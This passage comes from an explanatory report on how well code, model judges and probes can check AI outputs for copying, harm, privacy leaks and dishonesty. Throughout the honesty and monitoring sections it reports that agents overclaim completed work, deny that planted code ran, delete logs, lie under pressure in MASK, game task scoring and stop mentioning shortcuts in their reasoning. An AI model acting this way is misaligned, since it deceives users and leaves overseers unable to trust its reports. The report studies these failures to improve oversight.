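Ippolito and colleagues also built a filter that prevented a model from completing any sequence in the index. The filter worked as designed, but the model still sometimes produced text that a reader would recognize as nearly identical to the original. In a separate test without the filter, they found up to twice as much memorized text when they counted close copies as well as exact ones.

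A later paper, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), measures how likely a model is to produce a close copy of a passage from its training data. The method is to give the model the start of the passage, search for the most likely continuations, and add up the probabilities of those that differ from the original by no more than a few tokens. The total is a minimum, because the search doesn't find every close copy. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the older model Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of continuing with an exact copy. Two slightly different versions had chances of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the risk of an exact or close copy was at least 35.8%.

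Their method takes much less computation than generating thousands of samples, so they could apply it to many passages. OLMo 2 32B, an open model, could reproduce 1.42% of Wikipedia passages exactly, and 2.57% when close copies also counted. Some passages with no risk of being copied exactly had a more than 85% risk of being copied closely. These figures apply when someone supplies the start of a passage, so they don't measure how often the model copies text in ordinary use.

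Zhang and colleagues have a model rewrite the quoted passages, then check the text again. If a long quotation remains after several attempts, the system declines to answer. In a test on news articles, the longest exact overlap with the original fell from 542 characters to 54. The system can guarantee that no quotation from the indexed texts exceeds the limit, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that this ensures full copyright compliance. A rewrite whose longest quotation is just under the limit may still be a close copy.

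A similarity score alone can't settle whether an output infringes copyright. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) quotes a US court's view that infringement isn't limited to literal repetition. According to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), a mostly factual work is protected only against exact or nearly exact copying, while a highly creative work has much broader protection. Two outputs with the same similarity score could therefore differ in whether they infringe, depending on the work copied.

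### Why the same text can be safe or harmful

A program that reads only the text of an output must classify it the same way in every context, even when the context determines whether it is harmful. For example, stating the maximum safe dose of a painkiller is useful to a nurse or a worried parent, but could be dangerous in a reply to someone who has just said they want to hurt themselves. A sample scam email is useful in a staff training course but harmful in a customer's inbox.

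Giving the program the conversation helps, but people don't always explain what they want the text for. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) rates prompts from 1 to 5 by how easily their wording can be read as innocent. A prompt can score 5 even if its writer had a harmful purpose, because the scale covers only what a classifier could detect from the words.

### Scores and thresholds

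A content classifier, trained on texts labeled as harmful or harmless, scores each output, for example from 0 to 1. The wrapper blocks any output that scores above a threshold. Ordinary code compares the score with the threshold, but the score is a judgment about whether the output is harmful.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms. Suppose that a classifier checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The last two columns of this invented example show the total cost of its mistakes, counting each false alarm as 1:

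| Threshold | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs blocked | Cost if a miss counts as 10 | Cost if a miss counts as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 20 | 420 | 40,020 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 200 | 350 | 15,200 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1,500 | 1,530 | 4,500 |

The best threshold is 0.5 if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm and 0.2 if it is 1,000 times as bad. Someone has to decide how bad each mistake is before a developer can choose a threshold.

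Another approach is to limit the rate of false alarms. Hsu and Berlin ran their detector on 100,000 real chatbot conversations and set a threshold for each type of private data so that the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the conversations for that type. With 12 types of data, it could still wrongly flag up to 1,200 conversations in total. At these thresholds, the detector caught 97.6% of card numbers and 85.4% of tax numbers in the relabeled test set.

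### How often moderation classifiers are wrong

Some classifiers rarely block harmless text but miss a lot of harm. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of harmful medical questions, with almost no false alarms. Other classifiers flag too much harmless text. *Exstill* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models wrongly flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of items in a false-alarm test.

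The paper's own classifier wrongly flagged 9.8%, less than half the rate of a Qwen3Guard model that scored within a point of it at detecting harm. A better classifier can therefore reduce false alarms without missing more harm, which changing the threshold can't do.

Mistakes in the test labels can distort these rates. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that its smaller classifier missed 9.5% of harmful English texts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. After the labels were corrected, the rates were 3.1% and 3.2%. Most of the apparent misses were harmless texts mislabeled as harmful, but 97% of the apparent false alarms were real errors by the classifier.

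Even at the corrected rates, the classifier would make many errors when checking a large number of texts. If a service generated a million texts and one in 1,000 was harmful, the classifier would miss 31 harmful texts and block about 32,000 harmless ones.

### Differences between languages

Many classifiers do worse outside English. *Bielik Guard* (2026) found that multilingual classifiers wrongly flagged 16–17% of Polish prompts, judged by the classifiers' own safety rules. The study couldn't measure how many harmful prompts the classifiers missed, because people labeled only the prompts that at least one classifier had flagged.

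Other classifiers flag too little. *SingGuard* (2026) compares them by F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.84 on one multilingual set of prompts and 0.52 on another, while WildGuard scored 0.77 and 0.55. The second set was harder in general, so language doesn't explain the whole drop. But several classifiers had high precision only because they flagged so few harmful prompts in languages other than English.

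Tools for detecting private data can also work less well in languages other than English. Hsu and Berlin's detector found every card, Social Security and tax number in English that both sets of labels counted, but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu. After Presidio had removed private data, Krčo and colleagues could still identify 48% of people from English texts, 88% from Spanish and 86% from Chinese. GPT-4.1 removed private data about equally well in all three languages.

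Training a classifier on the languages it will check seems to help. *IndicGuard* (2026) trained one on 11 Indian languages, and its average F1 score was about 0.88, with little difference between languages. A company should still test each language separately, including those that few of its customers use.

### Writing the rule as an error rate

A rule such as "never write anything harmful" doesn't help a developer choose a threshold, because the only setting sure to have no misses is one that blocks everything. The results above support setting a tolerated error rate instead, as Amer and colleagues recommend for undecidable rules. The rule has to state the definition, the language and the kind of text it covers, because the measured rates changed with each of these.

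The travel company could split its three rules like this (the figures are only examples):

| Original rule | What code can enforce exactly | What needs a tolerated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never reveal private data | No message contains a card number from another customer's record | At most 1 in 1,000 messages to hotels reveals a health condition that the guest wants to hide |
| Never copy protected text | No message contains more than 100 consecutive characters from an indexed guidebook | At most 1 in 1,000 travel guides contains a close copy of a guidebook passage |
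| Never write anything harmful | No message contains a phrase from a fixed list | In English customer service, the classifier misses at most 5% of harmful replies and blocks at most 0.5% of harmless ones |

The rule needs limits on both missed detections and false alarms, because a developer could meet a limit on misses alone by blocking everything, or a limit on false alarms alone by blocking nothing. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test of 11 classifiers, reports recall and false alarms separately. Amer and colleagues add that the rule should specify who reviews the cases that the system gets wrong.

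A company that uses a classifier to block harmful content accepts some errors, even if its policy says "never". It can state how many by setting a tolerated error rate, though one objection is that this makes harm sound acceptable.

### When strict blocking makes sense

If a single miss could kill people, a company may reasonably accept thousands of false alarms. In the invented example above, if one miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the strictest of the three thresholds is justified, even though it blocks 1,500 harmless outputs. Strict blocking also does little harm when a service has no need for the topic. Unlike a medical assistant, a refund agent can refuse every question about drug doses with little inconvenience to its customers.

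A low threshold still lets some harmful content through. If a company can't tolerate any misses, it can have people approve a fixed set of messages in advance and let the model choose only among those. Code can enforce that rule exactly, but the safety of the messages depends on the reviewers' judgment, and an approved message may still be wrong for a particular reader.

Amer and colleagues warn that blocking can cause harm too. A strict filter might withhold a warning, a treatment or information someone needs to find a security flaw. In the painkiller example, a filter that blocks every mention of doses would protect the person at risk, but would also hide the maximum safe dose from a parent about to give a child too much.

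## Why intent and honesty cannot be read from an output alone

A message can be dishonest even if it keeps other customers' data private, copies nothing and harms nobody. The refund agent told its customer that it had checked for earlier refunds, but the log of its tool use shows no search for them, so the statement is false. Whether it is a lie or a mistake depends on what the agent believed and what it was trying to do, and the message could read the same in both cases.

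### Two systems, one text

Suppose two systems both falsely write "I checked for earlier refunds". One has confused this booking with another, and the other is lying to stop the customer from asking questions. A check that reads only the text must give both the same verdict on honesty, so it is wrong about one of them. A model judge or a human reader who sees only the text can't tell them apart either.

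This rules out certainty, but a text can still be evidence. Bayes' rule gives its strength:

odds of dishonesty after reading = odds before × (chance that a dishonest system writes this text ÷ chance that an honest one does)

Suppose one system in 100 is dishonest, so the odds of dishonesty are 1 to 99. If dishonest systems write a certain text twice as often as honest ones, reading it raises the odds only to 2 to 99. Ten such texts from independent runs of one system multiply the odds by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, which raises the probability of dishonesty to about 91%. But if a dishonest system writes exactly what an honest one would, even 10,000 texts leave the odds unchanged.

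### Changing the conditions

To find out what a model is aiming at, a developer has to find conditions in which different aims lead to different behavior. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably just responding to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything.

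The method has produced results with current models. *why do models task game*, a 2026 essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, examines models that exploit the way a task is scored. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points, which suggests that the behavior was not just a crude habit.

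The travel company could run a similar test by repeating the refund conversation a few hundred times and, in half of the runs, telling the agent that a program will compare its message with the log. The warning might remind the agent to search, so the company should compare only the runs in which the agent didn't search. If the false claim is equally common in those runs with and without the warning, it is probably a stock phrase. If the claim is much rarer with the warning, the agent's behavior depends on whether it expects a check.

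Such tests work only if the developer finds a condition that matters. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, thinks that today's models mostly seek rewards and aren't plotting toward a lasting goal. But in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, he warns that a model with a long-term goal could behave exactly like one that is only gaming a test.

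### Lying and being wrong

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. A fact check compares the statement with the world, but a lie is a mismatch between the statement and the speaker's belief. The refund customer's booking was for two nights, which gives four possible cases:

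| The agent believes | The agent tells the customer | Fact check | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nights | Two nights | True | Yes |
| Three nights | Three nights | False | Yes, but mistaken |
| Two nights | Three nights | False | No |
| Three nights | Two nights | True | No |

A program with access to the booking record can check whether each statement is true. It marks both the mistake in the second row and the lie in the third as false, and it passes the fourth row, where the agent tried to mislead the customer but happened to be right. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence of what the agent believed.

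People disagree about whether models have beliefs in the human sense. Ren and colleagues avoid the question by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives without pressure to answer differently, provided that its answers to related questions agree.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

MASK applies this definition to 1,500 examples, each built around a statement whose truth is known, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

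1. **Apply pressure.** A prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. It may ask for a misleading press statement, for example.
2. **Find the belief.** Neutral prompts ask the model the same question three times. For yes-or-no statements, two related questions test whether its answers fit together. If they don't, the model counts as having no belief.
3. **Extract the answers.** A model judge reads each reply and records which answer it commits to, if any.
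4. **Compare.** Ordinary code compares the answer under pressure with the belief to score honesty, and the belief with the truth to score accuracy.

The last step is exact, but it depends on the judge's reading of the replies. On 150 hand-labeled examples, the final result agreed with the human labels 86.4% of the time.

In the original test, models with more training computation were more accurate but tended to be less honest. Ten well-known models lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Some later models lie much less often. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK* scores models by the percentage of examples without a lie, and scores range from about 42 to 96. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests from April 2026, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

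Progress hasn't been steady, though. Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a 2026 preview of one researcher's results, covers seven newer models. Two were much more honest than the original trend predicts, but most of the others were not.

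A model can also score high while often evading questions. A model that dodges the question or has no stable belief counts as not lying, and Scale Labs reports that such responses make up roughly 25–35% of each model's total. A model that scores 95 might therefore give a plainly honest answer only about 65% of the time.

The main objection to MASK is that it doesn't test for intent. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they built the intent to mislead into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each answer. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it wrote the scene as fiction, describing its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze. MASK counts that reply as a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was deceiving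 anyone.

When asked whether various prompts looked like ones they would meet in real use, most of the Google models tested rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. This could distort the scores in either direction, since a model might lie more when it treats a prompt as fiction or less when it treats it as a test. MASK is good evidence about whether a model will contradict its usual answer under pressure, but weaker evidence about whether it would deceive a real customer.

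### Comparing an agent's report with its log

Code can check more when a model makes claims about its own actions, because the wrapper can log them. For the refund message, a program would check whether the agent searched for past refunds under this booking number before sending the message. If the log is complete and shows no such search, the claim is false. If part of the log is missing, the claim is unresolved. The developer also has to decide what counts as checking, since opening a booking record that lists refunds might be enough. The comparison is easier if the agent reports its actions in fixed fields, such as "searched earlier refunds".

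A message that contradicts the log doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive, since the agent may have mixed up two bookings or repeated a stock phrase. The company can block the message and run the search itself without knowing the reason. The reason matters more when the company decides whether to keep using the agent, because confusion between bookings and a willingness to deceive would cause different failures later.

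The log must be stored where the agent cannot alter or delete it. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) planted files that programs would load by mistake in place of the ones they needed. In one trial, an agent running on GLM-5.3 reported that the planted file had never run, although independent logs recorded 19 executions. In other trials, agents deleted or overwrote the file that showed the planted code had run, so a check of the workspace's final state would have missed the execution.

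In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured false reports on a larger scale. They asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and report what they had covered. Code searched each log for text from every file and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. A model judge then compared the agent's report with the list of opened files.

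| What happened | Share of 1,140 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 32.1% |
| It missed files and disclosed this | 13.3% |
| It missed files and didn't mention it | 18.7% |
| It missed files but claimed a complete review | 35.9% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it hadn't. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review demanding, so the rates don't apply to all agent work.

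AI agents also misreport ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's work in 37.24% of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a higher figure for AI research agents. On a benchmark called MLR-Bench, about 80% of the inspected cases contained fabricated or invalid experimental results.

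Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had corrected or withdrawn after a user objected. Most (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often made real progress. One agent reported that the number of open tasks had gone from 6 to 14, when it had added four and the total was ten. Code could catch that by counting the files. Another agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and wrote "Done". A program could catch this only if it had been given the destination the user wanted.

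Many claims need a judge for this reason. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agent's records and a guide to the common types of false claim. It caught 87.0% of the false or unsupported claims, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of its flags were correct. Even a perfect judge of this kind would show only that a report doesn't match the work, because the labels don't cover intent.

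Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for the false reports in their test. The scoring during training may have rewarded convincing summaries, so models learned to claim success without achieving it. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported. In that case, a model that had learned to do the work and one that had learned to claim it was done would have behaved identically throughout training, and would have differed only later, when the work became long or tedious.

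### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the refund agent had written "I'll skip the search and say I did it", that would be strong evidence of a lie. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), one model read another's reasoning to find reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring of a task instead of doing the task as intended. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs, and the monitor could be weaker than the model it monitored.

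The evidence is less reliable if training has put pressure on the reasoning itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Over the course of the run:

- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
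- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning them in the penalized run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives that run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

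The run also gives some support to the hopeful view, because the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. But a developer can make a model's reasoning unreliable evidence without aiming a penalty at shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 study of openly available models, used a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. The model learned to exploit the scoring while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

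Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's figures and notes that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model. A newer concern is that some reasoning may never be written down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a news report that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it do part of its reasoning outside the written sequence. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, an essay from the same month, the technique can make written reasoning less trustworthy, but nobody had reported this problem with Astra.

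An admission of deception in a model's reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence of deception than the lack of one is of honesty. Smith and colleagues consider it sound to label current models' behavior based on the models' reasoning, but warn that this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't state it there.

### Reading the model's internal activity

While a model produces text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a classifier on these numbers instead of the words. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

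score = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub> + b

Here the x values are the activations, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that deceptive examples score higher than honest ones. The same-output argument doesn't apply to a probe, because two systems that write the same text may have different activations.

Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but they were right 70–80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion parameters and more than 90% of the time on versions trained to reason. The hopeful reading is that deception becomes easier for probes to detect as models improve, and that a probe might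 catch a deceptive model whose words match an honest one's.

A probe that correctly classified 90% of deceptive answers and 90% of honest ones would have the same problem as the citation checkers. If one answer in 100 were deceptive, 11 of every 12 answers it flagged would be honest.

On a sceptical reading, nobody can yet be sure what these probes detect. To train or test a probe, researchers need examples they know are deceptive. Labeling those examples requires knowing what the model believed and intended, which is what the probe is supposed to reveal. A probe trained on arguments for wrong answers might respond to some feature of those arguments other than deception.

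Smith and colleagues show how easily a response can be mislabeled as deceptive. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter, which looks like deception. But it then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan, and a model trying to trick the user would be unlikely to reveal that. It may have been looking for a compromise between refusing and following the instruction.

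In one test, researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen even after they told it to stop roleplaying, and they concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, and a researcher who labeled it a lie would be training a lie-detection probe on an honest statement.

A probe trained on simple or staged deception might also recognize strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility, but testing it would require reliable examples of strategic deception, which they argue researchers don't yet have. They suggest looking for examples by changing a model's situation and checking whether its behavior follows its beliefs about the reader, as with the dog and the sceptical owner. Each kind of example may need its own investigation, so building a large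 set of trustworthy labels would take a long time.

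## Measuring how much risk the checks leave uncovered

The travel company can use code to check its agent's arithmetic, citations and payment limits, and a model judge to estimate whether sources support the agent's claims. It has no reliable check for intent. To decide whether these checks are enough, the company needs to estimate its residual risk, the expected harm that remains after all the checks have run.

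### Adding up the harm that gets through

An auditor can estimate residual risk in four steps:

1. **List the failures.** Write down each way the system can fail, including those that no check covers.
2. **Estimate how often each one occurs and how much harm it does.** The harm figures need a common unit, such as pounds.
3. **Measure the catch rate.** This is the share of failures of that type that the checks stop, so it is the same as recall.
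4. **Add up what remains.**

With one term for each type of failure, the formula is

residual risk = sum of (frequency × harm × (1 − catch rate))

Here is an invented example for 1,000 outputs, where one unit of harm is the cost of a fake citation:

| Failure | Number | Harm of each | Expected harm | Catch rate | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | 20 | 1 | 20 | 95% | 1 |
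| Unsupported claim | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Wrong payment | 1 | 200 | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| **Total** | **121** | | **320** | | **201** |

Two of the three failure types have a check, but the checks remove only 119 of the 320 units of expected harm (37%) and stop only about 16% of failures.

The table also shows where more work would reduce harm the most. A perfect citation check would remove only one more unit of harm. Raising the catch rate for wrong payments from 50% to 90% would remove 80, and a judge that caught 60% of the unsupported claims would remove 60.

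The result depends heavily on the harm figures, which are partly a matter of judgment. The same checks remove 21% of the expected harm if a wrong payment counts as 20 instead of 200, and 48% if it counts as 2,000, so an auditor should report the result for several plausible figures.

The formula also leaves out the harm from false alarms, which needs a separate term. A failure that nobody thought to list adds nothing to the total, so the estimate is likely to be too low. Catch rates are also hard to combine. If two checks each catch half of the wrong payments, together they catch 75% when their misses are independent, but only 50% when they miss the same ones.

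### Estimating frequencies and catch rates

To estimate how often a failure occurs, people can review a random sample of outputs, including ones that passed the automated checks. This works well for common failures, such as the unsupported claims in the example, but not for rare ones. If one output in 1,000 contains a wrong payment, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, people would have to review about 3,000 outputs and find no wrong payments.

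To estimate the risk of rare failures, a company can use its records of near misses, which are failures that a check or a person caught before they took effect. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends using either these records or tests with known error rates, because both let a company measure how often a system fails separately from how much harm each failure does. Aviation has a mature system for reporting near misses, while health care AI has less standardized ones. Counting only near misses understates the number of failures, because it leaves out the ones nobody caught. For example, if a monitor catches half of all wrong payments and has blocked five, the agent probably attempted about ten.

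A check's catch rate will usually be too high if it is measured on the same failures that were used to write the check. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested code checks on agents that gathered figures with tools and reported a total. One check recomputed the total from the tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. The first caught 60% of the failed runs, and the two together caught 96%. But Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures in those same runs. On 120 new runs, with the checks unchanged, the catch rates fell to 54% and 93%. The checks produced no false alarms in either set of runs.

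Even on new runs, an overall catch rate can hide large differences between types of failure. The checks caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of the eight failures involving hallucinated figures. An agent that hallucinated figures more often would therefore have a lower overall catch rate with the same checks. The checks also can't detect a plausible but wrong value in a tool's response without an outside source to compare it with.

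### How many written rules can code enforce?

It is easier to count how many of a system's written rules can be enforced by code. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) did this for three agents in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* and found that code could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements.

The study, which first appeared in April, began with 80 benchmarks that test whether agents are safe or secure. Of these, 61% gave the agent no explicit requirements, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only five had rules that were precise enough to verify and applied to all the agent's tasks. Hong and colleagues chose two of the five, τ²-bench for customer service and CAR-bench for in-car voice assistants. They treated each sentence of the two benchmarks' policies as a possible requirement.

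For variety, they added MedAgentBench, a test of agents that work with medical records. It had no safety policy, so they had GPT-5.2 write 50 rules without telling it that the study was about enforcement. They took another 38 from an automated hazard analysis, which lists ways a system could cause harm. The analysis produced 5,138 candidates, which they narrowed down using random sampling and a language model.

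They then labeled every candidate by hand. Some were out of scope because they only gave information, concerned something the agent couldn't control (such as how the system stores data) or made no sense with the available tools. They counted a requirement as enforceable if code could enforce it with any of six kinds of checks, such as comparing a request with a database or making the user confirm an action.

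| Agent | Candidates | In scope | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Voice assistant for cars | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| **Total** | **226** | **126** | **93 (74%)** |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. Most of the requirements that code couldn't enforce were of four kinds:

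- **Style.** A medical assistant must stay neutral.
- **Invented information.** The agent may give only information that came from the user or its tools.
- **Procedure.** The agent must ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense.** The agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

A developer can make some of these rules enforceable by changing them. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that rule, but a customer who writes "I want something for the delay" gets no compensation. The share of rules that code can enforce therefore depends partly on how much a developer is willing to change them.

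The share of requirements that code can enforce also depends on expert knowledge. Hong and colleagues built checks for 23 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed a medical expert, for example to list the right dosage units for each drug. Counting only the requirements that code actually enforced lowers the total from 74% to 66%. But they consider 74% a conservative estimate, because other kinds of check might enforce more.

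Without the checks, agents broke at least one rule that code can enforce in 20–78% of tasks, even though the rules were in their instructions. The checks reduced this to zero without lowering the share of tasks the agents completed. But the study counted only violations of those rules, so we can't tell from it how much harm breaking the other rules would do.

### A machine-written version of the medical rules

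*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, June 2026) describes an attempt to cover more of the 88 medical rules. A language model translated the policy into Cedar, a language for writing permissions. Ordinary software checked each version for errors and contradictions, and model judges checked whether it matched the policy's meaning. The researchers then replayed recorded agent runs to see which the new rules would have blocked.

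The new rules blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs (56%) that had already passed the earlier study's checks. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to broader coverage of the policy, but a block isn't necessarily a caught failure. The agent tried to change a medical record in 86 of the 300 runs, and the new rules blocked 85 of those, even though none of the original tasks called for breaking a rule. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before a change. Some of these blocks may have been right under the policy, but the study didn't measure how useful the agent remained. The 56% block rate therefore can't be used as a catch rate in the residual-risk formula.

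The new rules still left four whole sections of the policy unenforced, including those on clinical reasoning and refusing misuse. They also left several privacy rules unenforced, such as the one against helping to identify an anonymous patient. Mondl and colleagues say a program would need a content classifier to apply these.

### Rules that depend on context

Another estimate, from software development, shows how much the answer depends on the definition of "enforceable". For *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. About 83% of the rules concern something a computer system can observe, such as a command or the contents of a file, and the rest concern things like reasoning and style.

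Only 26% of the observable rules contain everything a program needs to apply them. One example is "Never push to main directly", which names both the action and the place. To apply "Run the full test suite before committing", a program also needs the command that runs the tests, which differs between projects. Other rules, such as one that forbids updating components without approval, depend on the current task.

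A program could therefore apply about 22% of the rules as written. If somebody supplies enough context, 83% could be a fair estimate instead.

### Why a share of rules isn't a share of risk

Counting rules gives each one the same weight, regardless of how often an agent would break it or how much harm would result. Suppose that code enforces nine of a company's ten rules. Without enforcement, the agent would break each of those nine once per 1,000 outputs, causing 1 unit of harm each time. It breaks the tenth ten times per 1,000 outputs, causing 10 units each time. Code enforces 90% of the rules but removes only 9 of the 109 units of expected harm, or 8%. If code enforced only the tenth rule, it would cover 10% of the rules and remove 92% of the harm.

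The count also depends on how people write the rules. When Hong and colleagues split 20 of their medical requirements into single conditions, they got 43, or 38 after removing duplicates, though the policy hadn't changed.

Finally, a count of rules leaves out failures that no rule covers. The travel company's monitor enforces all four refund rules, a share of 100%, but the £100.30 overpayment still went through.

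### Citation failures in court

Evidence about citations shows how easily an auditor could get the frequencies in the formula wrong. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, maintains a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on invented material from AI. It lists the errors in each case, such as fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresentations of real sources. These are the errors in 50 rulings from 9–23 January 2026:

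| Error | Rulings |
|---|---|
| Fabricated case | 47 |
| Misrepresented source | 17 |
| False quotation | 10 |
| Overturned case cited as good law | 2 |
| Neither a fabricated case nor a false quotation | 0 |

The three rulings without a fabricated case all had a false quotation, so all 50 contained an error that a program could in principle catch by looking up a case or searching its text. That includes the 17 rulings with a misrepresented source. The database can include rulings where a misrepresented source is the only error, and Charlotin appears to list one from October 2025.

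Lookups and text searches deal with nearly the whole problem in these rulings, but that may overstate how well they work in general. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, apart from a few where nobody confirmed that AI was used. A judge who finds a citation to a nonexistent case will suspect AI, but may take a misleading description of a real case for a lawyer's ordinary mistake and never mention AI. Charlotin records the AI tool only as "Implied" in 44 of the 50 entries.

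One entry covers a Kansas case in which the court didn't establish whether the brief contained any invented material. Charlotin ran his own checking software on the brief and found at least two fabrications or similar errors and several misrepresentations, but the entry counts one fabricated case and no misrepresentations.

### Citation failures in research reports

The research reports that Onweller and colleagues tested give a very different picture, because their pipeline examined the citations whether or not anyone had complained. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but the judge found no support for 23.2% of its cited claims. Only 1.3% of its links failed. Even if every dead link belonged to an unsupported claim, dead links could explain only 1.3 ÷ 23.2, or about 6%, of the failures. The same calculation for other models gives:

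| Model | Claims without support | Dead links | Most that dead links could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.2% | 1.3% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.2% | 1.7% | 4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 61.1% | 0.7% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 5.9% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.7% | 19.2% | 29% |

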